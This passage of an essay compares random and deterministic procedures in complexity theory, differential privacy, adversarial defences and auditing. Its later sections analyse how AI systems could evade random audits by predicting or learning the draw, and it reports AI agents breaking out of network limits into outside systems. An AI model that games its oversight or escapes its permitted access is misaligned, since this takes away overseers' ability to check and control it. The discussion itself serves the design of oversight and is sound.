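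Steinhardt uses P versus BPP to argue against the idea that better reasoning can always replace randomness. If that idea were generally true, one would expect P = BPP to be easy to prove, and it isn't. Some critics replied that the comparison is unfair because the randomized program may err on any input with a small probability, while the deterministic one may never err. But a deterministic program is either right or wrong on a given input, so if it were allowed to fail on a few inputs, it would matter which ones. A program that adds correctly except that it returns 3 for 1 + 1 is useless, however rarely that sum comes up.

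Most researchers nevertheless expect P and BPP to be equal. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) notes that John Gill, who defined BPP, conjectured the opposite. Opinion moved after Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, a result the paper also describes. The proof turns the hard problem into a generator whose output no program of the relevant size can distinguish from coin flips. The generator's seed is so short that a deterministic program can try every seed and take the majority answer.

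This would support Jaynes's view in an odd way because, as Steinhardt points out, a proof would probably rely on numbers that look random enough and hardly at all on careful thought about which inputs are likely.

Without any assumption, researchers can prove less. Fortnow and Gasarch outline an argument by Clemens Lautemann that replaces the coin flips with two nested searches. If the right answer for an input is yes, nearly all the possible strings of coin flips lead the program to accept, and a small number of shifted copies of this accepting set can cover every possible string. If the right answer is no, the accepting set is too small for the same number of copies to cover every string. So the answer is yes exactly when *there is* a choice of shifts such that *every* string lies in one of the copies. If P equalled NP, a program could carry out both searches quickly, so P would equal BPP.

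AI systems have settled many related questions in 2026. The most closely related result is OpenAI's October proof for computations with very little memory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) also lists a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields and a deterministic construction of Ramanujan graphs, which are exceptionally well-connected networks, for every fixed number of links per point. The graph construction narrows the gap behind another of Steinhardt's arguments, that mathematicians can often get well-connected networks by random choice long before anyone can build them by design.

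P versus BPP appears to still be open. In June 2026, Fortnow considered even a far weaker result out of reach, that deterministic programs can solve every BPP problem in less than exponential time (Computational Complexity, 2026). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), an October paper on AI agents that check and improve their own work, still has to assume P = BPP for some of its theorems. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity, the proof provides no technique for ordinary computation in its full power. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's condition concerns that kind of computation.

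The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it must take to solve one standard search problem. In response, Aaronson lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it only to 96%. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's condition could still hold, because it requires only that some exponential-time problem be hard, and that problem may lie well outside NP. But the refutation suggests some caution about treating a widely shared belief in hardness as nearly a proof.

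Even a proof that P = BPP would not help the guard, because the two classes concern problems where the input is already fixed and only the answer matters. The next two cases depend on what someone else can infer or predict.

### Privacy needs noise

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a procedure's outputs. Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

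Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. With δ = 1 the condition is empty, since no probability exceeds 1.

A deterministic procedure can meet this definition with δ below 1 only by ignoring the data. Suppose *M* is deterministic and gives different outputs on two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record. Let *S* contain only the output *M*(*D*). The left side of the inequality is then 1, and the right side is δ because the probability that *M*(*D*′) falls in *S* is 0. The definition would require 1 ≤ δ, which contradicts δ < 1. *M* must therefore give the same output whenever two data sets differ in one record. Changing one record at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so *M* gives the same output for all data sets of a given size.

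The proof holds regardless of computing power, and a cleverer deterministic procedure cannot avoid its conclusion. However, a small amount of randomness is enough to learn something useful. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 75%, compared with 25% for someone who hasn't. For either answer, the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so each answer is private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

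If a share *t* of the people have cheated, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5*t*. A result of 35% yes answers therefore points to a true share of about 20%. The randomization makes this estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered truthfully.

The usual ways to derandomize fail here. Averaging over the noise recovers the exact answer the noise was meant to hide. Publishing the seed lets anyone work out which people answered truthfully. Keeping the seed secret can work, but the protection then comes from choosing the seed at random, and each further answer computed from the same data weakens that protection.

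Google used the same principle to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. At each training step, the method calculates how each sequence of text would change the model, caps the size of that change, adds the changes together and adds random noise. Google gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, changing one sequence can make any outcome of training at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person, so it is much weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. Google judged the model about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

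The finished weights are the outcome of the random training, and Google could publish them without weakening the guarantee, but the noise has to stay secret. Running the model at temperature zero doesn't weaken the guarantee either.

### Checking a more powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a *verifier* with limited computing time questions a *prover* who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of any true statement of the relevant kind. If the statement is false, any prover should have only a small probability of convincing the verifier. An overseer who checks claims by a more capable AI system is in a position similar to the verifier's.

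If the verifier is deterministic, the conversation can prove nothing that a written proof couldn't. The prover knows the verifier's program, so it can predict every question and write down the whole exchange in advance. The verifier can then check that each question in this transcript is the one its program would have asked, and that the program accepts. No such transcript exists for a false statement, because a lying prover could give the same answers live and convince the verifier, which a sound protocol rules out. So a deterministic verifier can be convinced only of statements that have short, quickly checkable proofs, which is the class NP.

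With coin flips, the verifier can check every statement that a program could decide with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Fortnow and Gasarch give this result as IP = PSPACE. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it, so the advantage of randomness with a single prover is still unproven. The advantage is proven for several provers who cannot communicate. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that the verifier can then check everything in NEXP, a class known to be larger than NP. A deterministic verifier can check only statements in NP, even with several provers, because each prover can prepare its answers in advance.

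A test for networks shows what the coin does. Two networks are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. To prove that they are isomorphic, a prover can simply present the renumbering. It is less obvious what to present if they are not. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do it with a conversation in the 1980s:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks.
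2. It renumbers the points of that network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network it came from, and the verifier checks this against the coin.

Suppose one network is a square of four points and the other is a triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner. Both have four links. An honest prover always identifies the network correctly, however the verifier renumbers its points, because only the second network has a point with three links.

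Suppose a lying prover claims that two squares with differently numbered corners are not isomorphic. A square's corners can be numbered in three ways that give different links, and random renumbering makes each equally likely, whichever square the verifier started with. The picture the prover receives therefore gives no information about how the coin landed, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds, with a new coin flip each time, is less than one in a million.

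If the prover can see the coin, it can name the right network every time without looking at the picture, so its answers don't show whether the networks differ. The same is true if the verifier follows a fixed sequence that the prover knows, even if the sequence looks random. Seeing the renumbering would generally be as bad, since the prover could undo it and recognize the original.

This particular test needs the coins to stay secret, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that for every interactive proof with hidden coins there is another, usually more complicated, in which the verifier shows the prover its coins as it flips them. The prover still must not know a flip before giving the answers that precede it.

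## The view that randomness weakens a defence

In the test for networks, repetition helped the verifier because a lying prover had to guess right 20 times in a row. A classifier that anyone can query is in the prover's position, because it has to be right every time. If a spam filter decides partly by chance, a spammer can resend the same message until one wrong decision lets it through. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. Based on experiments with image classifiers from early 2023, they advise designers to avoid randomness in defences whenever they can.

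### Repeated attempts

Suppose a randomized classifier labels a certain input correctly with probability *p* and draws independently on every try. The probability that it is right *N* times in a row is *p*ᴺ. If *p* is 0.9, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about 12%, so an attacker who submits the input 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one error. The attacker only needs to resubmit the input and see the label that comes back. A fixed classifier that is right on 90% of inputs gives the same answer each time, so it is still right on 90% of inputs after 20 tries at each. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that even a randomized classifier with 99% accuracy on each input will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

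How much the retries matter depends on how the errors are spread across inputs. Suppose two randomized classifiers both average 90% accuracy. One is right 90% of the time on every input, so after 20 tries on each input it has avoided any error on only 12% of them. The other is always right on 80% of inputs and right half the time on the rest, so after 20 tries it has still avoided any error on 80%.

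Voting moves a classifier towards the second pattern. Suppose an image has two plausible labels and a smoothed classifier takes a vote over 100 noisy copies. If the base classifier is correct on 70% of noisy copies, the vote is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. If the base classifier is correct on only 60%, a single vote is correct about 97% of the time, but the chance that 20 votes in a row are all correct is only about 58%. Retries therefore mainly threaten borderline images.

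Repeating a query can also reveal information even when no single answer is wrong. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that distorts the scores a classifier returns, to mislead attackers who use them as a guide. The paper notes that if a random version were used, an attacker could repeat one query until two different scores came back, and tell from the pair which one to follow.

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

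An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly after such an attack. Lucas and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, for three defences that add random noise to the image. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote among the labels. The energy-based defence and the diffusion defence use a trained model to clean the noisy image, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

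To measure the effect of retries on smoothing, they had the base classifier label 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, split the copies into groups, and took a vote within each group. The randomized version lost accuracy as the number of tries grew. It was less robust than the fixed-seed version at every group size they tested, including 100, the size that the designers of randomized smoothing had used.

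They then tested whether the noise helps against an attacker who knows the model's internals and calculates the pixel changes that will raise its error most. Random and fixed-seed smoothing had the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five copies, even though a known seed voids smoothing's mathematical certificate. The random and fixed-seed versions of the energy-based defence performed nearly identically throughout.

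The diffusion defence, by contrast, had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, which is reasonable given these numbers, but a loss of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their general claim that fixing the noise does not reduce robustness. Varying the noise clearly had some effect, but this may not have been due to secrecy, because anyone who has read the code knows the three recycled patterns. The attack may instead have been too weak to cope with noise that changed between runs.

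### Later tests of the diffusion defence

Later work supports the suspicion about the attack. The cleaning takes many steps, and calculating how a change to the original pixels affects the final label used to need more memory than researchers had, so they approximated it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the approximation by saving the intermediate images and recalculating the steps between them when needed. The diffusion defence had 70.64% robust accuracy in its original evaluation, but only 42.75% against their exact attack, which averages over 20 draws of the noise. The attacker didn't know the noise the defence would use in the final test, so the difference comes only from better calculation.

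An attacker who does know the noise can do more damage. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report these results for a diffusion defence on CIFAR-10:

| What the attacker does | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the randomness | 71.9% |
| Averages over many draws | 59.3% |
| Knows the noise, which stays fixed | 23.7% |

The noise affects the cleaned image far more than the attacker's changes do. When Liu and Wei prepared an attack for one noise pattern and tested it under another, the classifier still labelled 77.4% of images correctly. They call most of the apparent robustness *masking*, meaning the noise hides weaknesses from the attacker without removing them. They attribute the remaining 23.7% to the cleaning itself. That figure is much lower than the 67% in the 2023 experiment, probably in part because Lucas and colleagues ran the attack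 code published with each defence.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, reach a conclusion more favourable to randomness from similar evidence. They compared a version of the defence that draws noise only at the start with one that also draws noise during the cleaning. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the first version lost almost all its robustness, while the second kept a good part of it until the attacker also knew the noise drawn during the cleaning. They think randomness is the main source of the defence's strength, and suggest both improving the cleaning and adding more randomness. However, a first trial of extra randomness slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

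Whether this protection counts as masking depends on what the attacker can find out. The guard with two doors also loses twice as much to an attacker who sees the draw, but that doesn't make the guard's strategy an illusion. The attacker caused the drop from 70.64% to 42.75%, however, without learning any draws, so that part of the original score never reflected real protection. Better attacks may lower the remaining 42.75% too.

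### Why random defences are hard to evaluate

These revisions illustrate another complaint by Lucas and colleagues, that randomness makes defences harder to evaluate. Most strong attacks follow the slope of the classifier's error as the pixels change. Random noise makes the error vary from one run to the next, so the evaluator can't easily tell whether the underlying model is robust or merely hard to measure. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found large spikes in the error of a newer image defence. With the randomness switched off, the error changed smoothly. An attack that averaged over the noise broke the defence.

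The same evaluation describes a way to test the attack. The evaluator retrains the classifier's last layer so that every input is certain to have a misclassified neighbour, then runs the attack. If the attack can't find these errors, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

An evaluator can also search a fixed defence for errors by brute force. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of possible changes to an image, try every point on a grid, and compare the errors they find with those a slope-following attack finds in the same slice. On an older defence that was already deterministic, the grid search found 95% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, while a single run of the slope-following attack found 63%. On an undefended model, the single run found 92%. The defence was making errors harder to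 find rather than rarer. An evaluator learns much less from a grid search of a random defence, since each point may give a different answer on the next try.

Randomness can distort scores in either direction. Du and colleagues evaluated the diffusion defence three times on the same 60 altered images. They got robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with one draw per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 draws per image. An earlier attack had reportedly reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 46.88%, but when they reran it and checked each altered image over 50 draws, they got 61.57%. They warn that evaluators overstate an attack if they count it as successful as soon as the defence fails on any draw, so the repeated-attempt argument also describes a source of measurement error.

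*Stochastic Security* (2020) instead proposes judging the classifier by its average scores over all possible draws, which an evaluator can estimate closely with enough draws. Averaging doesn't help if the attack is weak for other reasons. The paper's own energy-based defence, which is not the one Lucas and colleagues tested, had a robust accuracy of 54.9%. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother internal function so that they could calculate exact slopes, and its robust accuracy fell to 6.08%.

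Thorough tests also take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight graphics cards to test 1,024 ordinary-sized photographs with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step. They note that an attacker needs this computation too, which gives some protection in practice.

The problem also affects text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that reduced most of the fixed defences it was tried on to nearly 0% robustness. Several defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the text still scored over 60%. Their true robustness is probably low, according to the paper, which treats the scores as a failure of the attack and so recommends adding proven lower bounds on robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally that adding randomness rarely benefits a defence that has no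 principled use for it.

### Unequal treatment of like cases

Random classifiers also raise a fairness question. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that such classifiers often result from training under a constraint, which may itself be a fairness requirement. If a bank's classifier approves a certain kind of loan application with probability 50%, two applicants with identical records may get different answers, and so may one applicant who applies twice. Wu and colleagues trace this inconsistency to the same cause as the weakness against repeated attacks.

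The bank could make its answers consistent by using a formula to compute a threshold between 0 and 1 from the details of each application. It approves the loan if the classifier's probability is at least the threshold. The same application then always gets the same answer, and the bank approves about 500 of 1,000 different applications with a probability of 50%. But changing one unimportant detail changes the threshold. Wu and colleagues prove that this method can be almost as unfair to similar applicants as tossing a separate coin for each.

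Alternatively, the bank could draw one threshold for everybody. Applicants with probabilities of 50% and 52% then get different answers only if the threshold falls between them, which has a 2% chance. But the bank then approves or refuses all 1,000 applicants at 50% together. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which two applications usually get the same threshold if they are similar and different thresholds otherwise.

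The complaint about fairness also applies to fixed classifiers. Any fixed classifier that approves some applicants and rejects others has a boundary, and nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of it always get opposite decisions. A randomized classifier can raise the probability of approval gradually, so that nearly identical applicants have nearly identical chances, though their results may differ. Whether people object more to random decisions or to arbitrary cut-offs probably depends on whether they care more about results or chances.

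*ADS-C* (2026), a security design, also uses one lasting random draw per input. It distorts a classifier's answers to stop others from training a copy on them, and takes its random choices for each input from a fixed seed. Repeating a question therefore reveals nothing new, but an input that gets a wrong answer always gets it. Where near-identical inputs have separate draws, as with the bank's individual thresholds, an attacker can also retry by making trivial changes to the input.

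### The case against fixing the draw

With a fixed rule, an attacker gains nothing by retrying the same input, but can study the rule because it doesn't change. Suppose an attacker has one image that fools a randomized classifier a tenth of the time, and another that always fools a fixed classifier. If each image is used 1,000 times, the randomized classifier makes about 100 errors and the fixed one makes 1,000, but both have failed if a single error is all that matters.

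The comparison between 12% and 90% also assumes that the attacker needs to get one particular input through. An attacker who can use any of 20 unrelated inputs does just as well against the fixed classifier as against the randomized one. If the fixed classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of the 20 is again 88%, and the attacker can then reuse that input indefinitely.

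Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, reply to the repeated-attempt argument by separating the two goals. They measure the average error over the long run, against an attacker who may query the classifier any number of times but cannot know or influence the random draw that decides each answer. By that measure, whether randomizing helps depends on which fixed classifiers are available. The average is a sensible measure for a spam filter, where each error does a little harm, but a poor one where a single error could be disastrous, for instance if a language model refuses a dangerous request in most samples but answers it in a few.

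Randomness has also worked better against attackers who can only send queries and see scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies a classifier's scores by a random factor. An attack that averaged several queries at each step succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older random defence and 70% against two others. Against the same attack, the new defence cut the success rate by at least about 45%, and a wider range of factors forced the attacker to average over more queries. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against such attacks, and their advice is for defences that must withstand an attacker who knows the model's internals.

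The argument about retries also assumes that a failed try does the attacker little harm. A limit on attempts weakens the argument considerably. With *p* at 0.9, the defence responds correctly to all three tries 73% of the time, compared with 12% for 20 tries. If a failed try exposes the attacker, the same formula favours the defence, so the reviewer who rolls a die for each output will probably catch at least one of ten faults.

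## Random audits: what the inspected party can predict

In an audit, a party that misbehaves repeatedly is more likely to be caught, because it has to escape a check every time. The other benefits of choosing checks at random depend on whether the auditor wants to deter misconduct, catch it, or estimate how common it is. A rule that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. If an audit deters all misconduct, there is none left to catch. A reviewer who reads only suspicious-looking outputs may catch many faults but still not know whether 1% or 10% of all outputs are faulty.

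### Catching faults and estimating how common they are

The chance that *n* random checks find at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the fraction of outputs that are faulty. If 1% of outputs are faulty, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance takes roughly 3/*f* checks, so the number rises to about 3,000 if only one output in a thousand is faulty.

The reviewer can also use the formula to put an upper limit on the fault rate. If 300 random checks find nothing, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, since at a higher rate the checks would find a fault at least 95% of the time. This holds for ten thousand outputs or ten million, and wherever the faults are, provided that nobody placing them could predict which outputs would be checked. It also assumes that the reviewer recognizes a fault on reading it. A reviewer who notices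 only half of all faults needs about 600 checks for the same confidence.

Random checks are a poor way to catch a single disastrous output. If one of 10,000 outputs contains sabotage, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Reading the outputs with warning signs will work better, at least until the system learns to avoid producing those signs.

The reviewer can focus partly on risky outputs and still estimate the overall fault rate by giving those outputs a higher audit probability and recording the probabilities used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs look risky. The reviewer checks each of those with probability 50% and each of the rest with probability 5%, and finds ten faults among the risky outputs and one among the others. About 12% of the roughly 95 checked outputs are faulty, which greatly overstates the overall rate. Dividing each fault found by its audit probability corrects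 this. The ten faults count as 20 and the single fault counts as another 20, giving an estimate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This estimate is rough because half of it depends on one output, but the heavier checking of risky outputs doesn't bias it. The correction is impossible if some outputs had no chance of being checked, or if the reviewer chose them by feel and can't say what their chances were.

### The audit probability that deters

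Deterrence depends on what the inspected party expects before it acts. Suppose an AI system gains 2 by cutting a corner, whether or not it is audited, and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. If the audit probability is *a*, cutting the corner is worth 2 − 10*a* on average. This is negative when *a* is above 0.2, so a system that weighs gains and losses this way will do the work properly. In general, the audit probability has to exceed the gain divided by the penalty.

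This arithmetic implies that a large enough penalty allows inspection to be rare, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) takes this result as its benchmark. With a penalty of 100, the reviewer needs to check only slightly more than 2% of outputs. A person can't pay a fine larger than their wealth, but the developer of an AI system can write almost any penalty into its training objective.

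The threshold applies separately to each opportunity. An audit probability of 21% deters a gain of 2 but not a gain of 3, which requires more than 30%. A reviewer who checks every output with the same probability therefore either audits low-gain outputs more than necessary or fails to deter cutting corners on high-gain ones. The chance that a check succeeds matters as much as the chance that it happens. If the reviewer notices a cut corner only half the time, the threshold for a gain of 2 doubles from 20% to 40%.

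### When the auditor cannot commit

So far, the reviewer has committed to an audit probability. Without commitment, the reviewer decides whether to audit each output based on what seems worthwhile at the time, and the system predicts this. Economists call this situation an *inspection game*. Suppose an audit lowers the payoff to the reviewer's side by 1, and an undetected cut corner lowers it by 4.

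As with the guard's two doors, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the reviewer never audits, the system always cuts corners, and then auditing becomes worthwhile. If the reviewer always audits, the system never cuts corners, and then every audit is a waste of money. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomize, and each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent:

- The system is indifferent when 2 − 10*a* = 0, so the reviewer audits 20% of the time.
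- The reviewer is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals the expected cost of skipping it. If the system cuts corners with probability *m*, this means 1 = 4*m*, so *m* is 25%.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty doubles to 20, the reviewer's condition doesn't change, so the system still cuts corners 25% of the time. The system's condition becomes 2 − 20*a* = 0, so the reviewer audits only 10% of the time, down from 20%. The share of outputs in which the system cuts corners undetected therefore rises from 20% to 22.5%.

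| | Audit probability | Outputs with a cut corner | Reviewer's average loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty 10 | 20% | 25% | 1 |
| No commitment, penalty 20 | 10% | 25% | 1 |
| Commitment, penalty 10 | just over 20% | none | about 0.2 |
| Commitment, penalty 20 | just over 10% | none | about 0.1 |

The committed reviewer audits about as often as the uncommitted one but loses much less, because the system has no reason to cut corners. With commitment, higher penalties also reduce the auditing needed. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for a wider class of audits, showing that whenever the penalty rises, a committed auditor can reduce the audit probability in proportion without changing anyone's incentives.

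Once the system behaves, each audit looks pointless, and a reviewer with other work will be tempted to skip it. This temptation makes commitment both valuable and difficult. It is also a reason to take the decision away from the reviewer, for instance by having a program make the random draws and someone else confirm that the required audits took place. Bodkin and colleagues' rule that auditors may not drop a randomly selected audit has this effect.

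*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the version without commitment to two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. The equilibrium has the same form as the one above, with an added penalty for the auditor when it challenges a good answer. This penalty can increase misconduct. In the reviewer's example, a penalty of 1 for each audit of honest work raises the equilibrium rate of misconduct from 25% to 40%, because the reviewer now has to expect more misconduct before an audit is worthwhile.

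They also point out that learning agents generally don't settle at this equilibrium. A model in training changes its behaviour a little at a time in whatever direction currently increases its reward, so the auditor may check less carefully once the solver improves, which gives the solver an incentive to get worse. To counter this, they keep changing the rewards. A controller chooses among eight reward tables, trains both models for a while under the chosen one, measures how well the pair does on separate problems, and chooses again, favouring tables that have worked and occasionally trying others.

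They tested this on programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with seven billion parameters, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. With the controller, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds. It ended at 60.8% and 59.8% with two fixed reward tables, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. On 400 problems from another collection, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed tables.

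Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On the second collection, the controller's solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the comparison solver, and it scored worse on the value measure that the training was supposed to raise. Each method was also trained only once. The results are encouraging about changing incentives during training, but they provide little evidence about random audits, because no version had an auditor committed to a set audit probability.

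### Counting to five

If a system can predict that every fifth output will be checked, the checks deter nothing on the other four. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for managing long-lived personal AI agents, draws the same conclusion. Its scheduler uses a fixed calculation to choose which kinds of check detect the most for the resources they use, then assigns them to the agent's claims at random, because "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". That is a slight exaggeration, since the agent still does the checked fifth properly, which may be useful if the reviewer can choose which fifth it is.

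Checking every fifth output can work if the schedule stays secret. Suppose the reviewer picks the starting point at random from the first five outputs and gives no feedback until all the work is in. As far as the system knows, each output then has a 20% chance of being checked, the same as if the reviewer had made a separate 1-in-5 random draw for each one.

Even with a secret starting point, the schedule isn't as good as separate rolls at catching a group of faults. If ten faults happen to be spaced five places apart, the schedule has a 20% chance of catching all ten and otherwise catches none, while separate rolls have an 89% chance of catching at least one. Both rules catch two faults on average, so a penalty for each fault caught deters equally well under either. But separate rolls are much better if a single catch is enough to trigger an investigation.

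These comparisons assume that whoever picks the cases picks at random. As companies hand more administrative work to AI agents, the picker may be a language model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four models to send about 1% of customer requests for human review, chosen at random and regardless of content. Each request had a long random identification number. Given 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose nine, close to the target, but its choices depended on the identification numbers. In a second batch of 1,008, it chose 17 of the 18 requests whose numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could influence the numbers could predict which requests a human would see.

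The other three models mostly failed more simply, by choosing too few requests. In the first batch, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose none, Claude Sonnet 5 chose two and GPT-6 Luna chose four. Telling the models not to use the identification number or any other part of the request made things worse, and all four then chose nothing in 96 tries each. But when each request came with a random number drawn by ordinary software, the models almost always followed it, so it makes sense to make the draw outside the model. Ezaki and colleagues think their results also matter for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. AI control also relies on sending some randomly chosen outputs for review.

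An opponent might also learn the result of a properly random draw before acting. Gans and Holden show that if it can do so by giving up some of its payoff, the audit probability needed for deterrence has a minimum that higher penalties can't lower. Suppose again that the system gains 2 by cutting a corner, and that it must give up 0.5 to learn the draw. A system that knows the draw cuts corners only when no audit is coming, so it never incurs the penalty. Learning the draw is worth 2(1 − *a*) − 0.5 on average, which is positive unless the audit probability *a* is at least 75%. With the draw hidden and a penalty of 1,000, an audit probability just above 0.2% would be enough. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to a leak. The obvious precaution is to make the draw only after the system has submitted its work.

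### Penalties that only take back the gain

Economists have studied the choice between random and fixed checks since the late 1970s, under the name *costly state verification*. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender can find out how much a borrower earned only by paying for an audit. If every audit must follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, with the borrower owing a set amount and the lender auditing whenever the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend also gave examples in which random audits are cheaper.

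Suppose a borrower has earned 150 and owes 100, but would owe only 40 if the business had failed. A borrower who falsely claims failure pays 40 if nobody checks and forfeits the whole 150 if the lender does. With audit probability *a*, lying costs 40 + 110*a* on average, which exceeds the honest 100 when *a* is above about 55%. The lender can therefore deter lying without auditing every claim of failure, and choosing which claims to audit at random saves almost half the cost. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that this holds quite generally when the inspected party dislikes risk and always has something left to lose. In their model, the best scheme also pays a bonus to those whose audited reports prove true, which strengthens the incentive to be honest because a liar can never collect it.

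Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman found the opposite in 2014 for a different problem. Suppose a university has money for one new post, every department wants it, and checking a department's case takes time. No money changes hands, and the only penalty for exaggerating is not getting the post. The best procedure uses no randomness. The university names a favoured department and a threshold in advance. If no other department claims a value above the threshold, after a deduction for the time a check takes, the favoured one gets the post without a check. Otherwise, the university checks the department with the highest claim and gives it the post if the claim is true.

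Whether a random audit deters lying depends partly on what the liar can lose. A department with a weak case will not get the post by being honest, so exaggerating is worth a try if the claim has even a small chance of escaping a check. More generally, if misconduct gains *g*, an audit with probability *a* merely takes the gain back, and honest behaviour earns nothing, then misconduct has an expected value of *g*(1 − *a*), which is positive whenever *a* is below 100%.

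AI agents can easily end up in this position. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their network limits and got into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Gans and Holden, most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. Breaking the rules was never worse for them than giving up. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, among other remedies. In the simple example, if misconduct gains 2 and an honest admission of failure earns 1, an audit probability above 50% is enough even when an audit can only take back the gain.

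The same issue arises when a company pays a provider to run AI models, because the provider may secretly use a cheaper model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer first runs a cheap, unreliable test and can then pay for a thorough inspection. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the customer, the good model costs the provider 1, and only an inspection, which also costs 1, can show which model the provider used. If the customer always inspects, the payment and the inspection use up the whole value of the work.

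The customer could instead inspect with probability 10% and pay 10 if the inspection finds good work, and nothing otherwise. The provider still receives 1 on average, but inspections now cost only 0.1 on average, so the customer keeps 0.9. With a 1% chance of inspection and a payment of 100, the customer keeps 0.99. There is no best contract, because a rarer inspection with a larger payment is always slightly better. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical, because they promise enormous sums with tiny probabilities and would deter any provider who is even slightly risk-averse.

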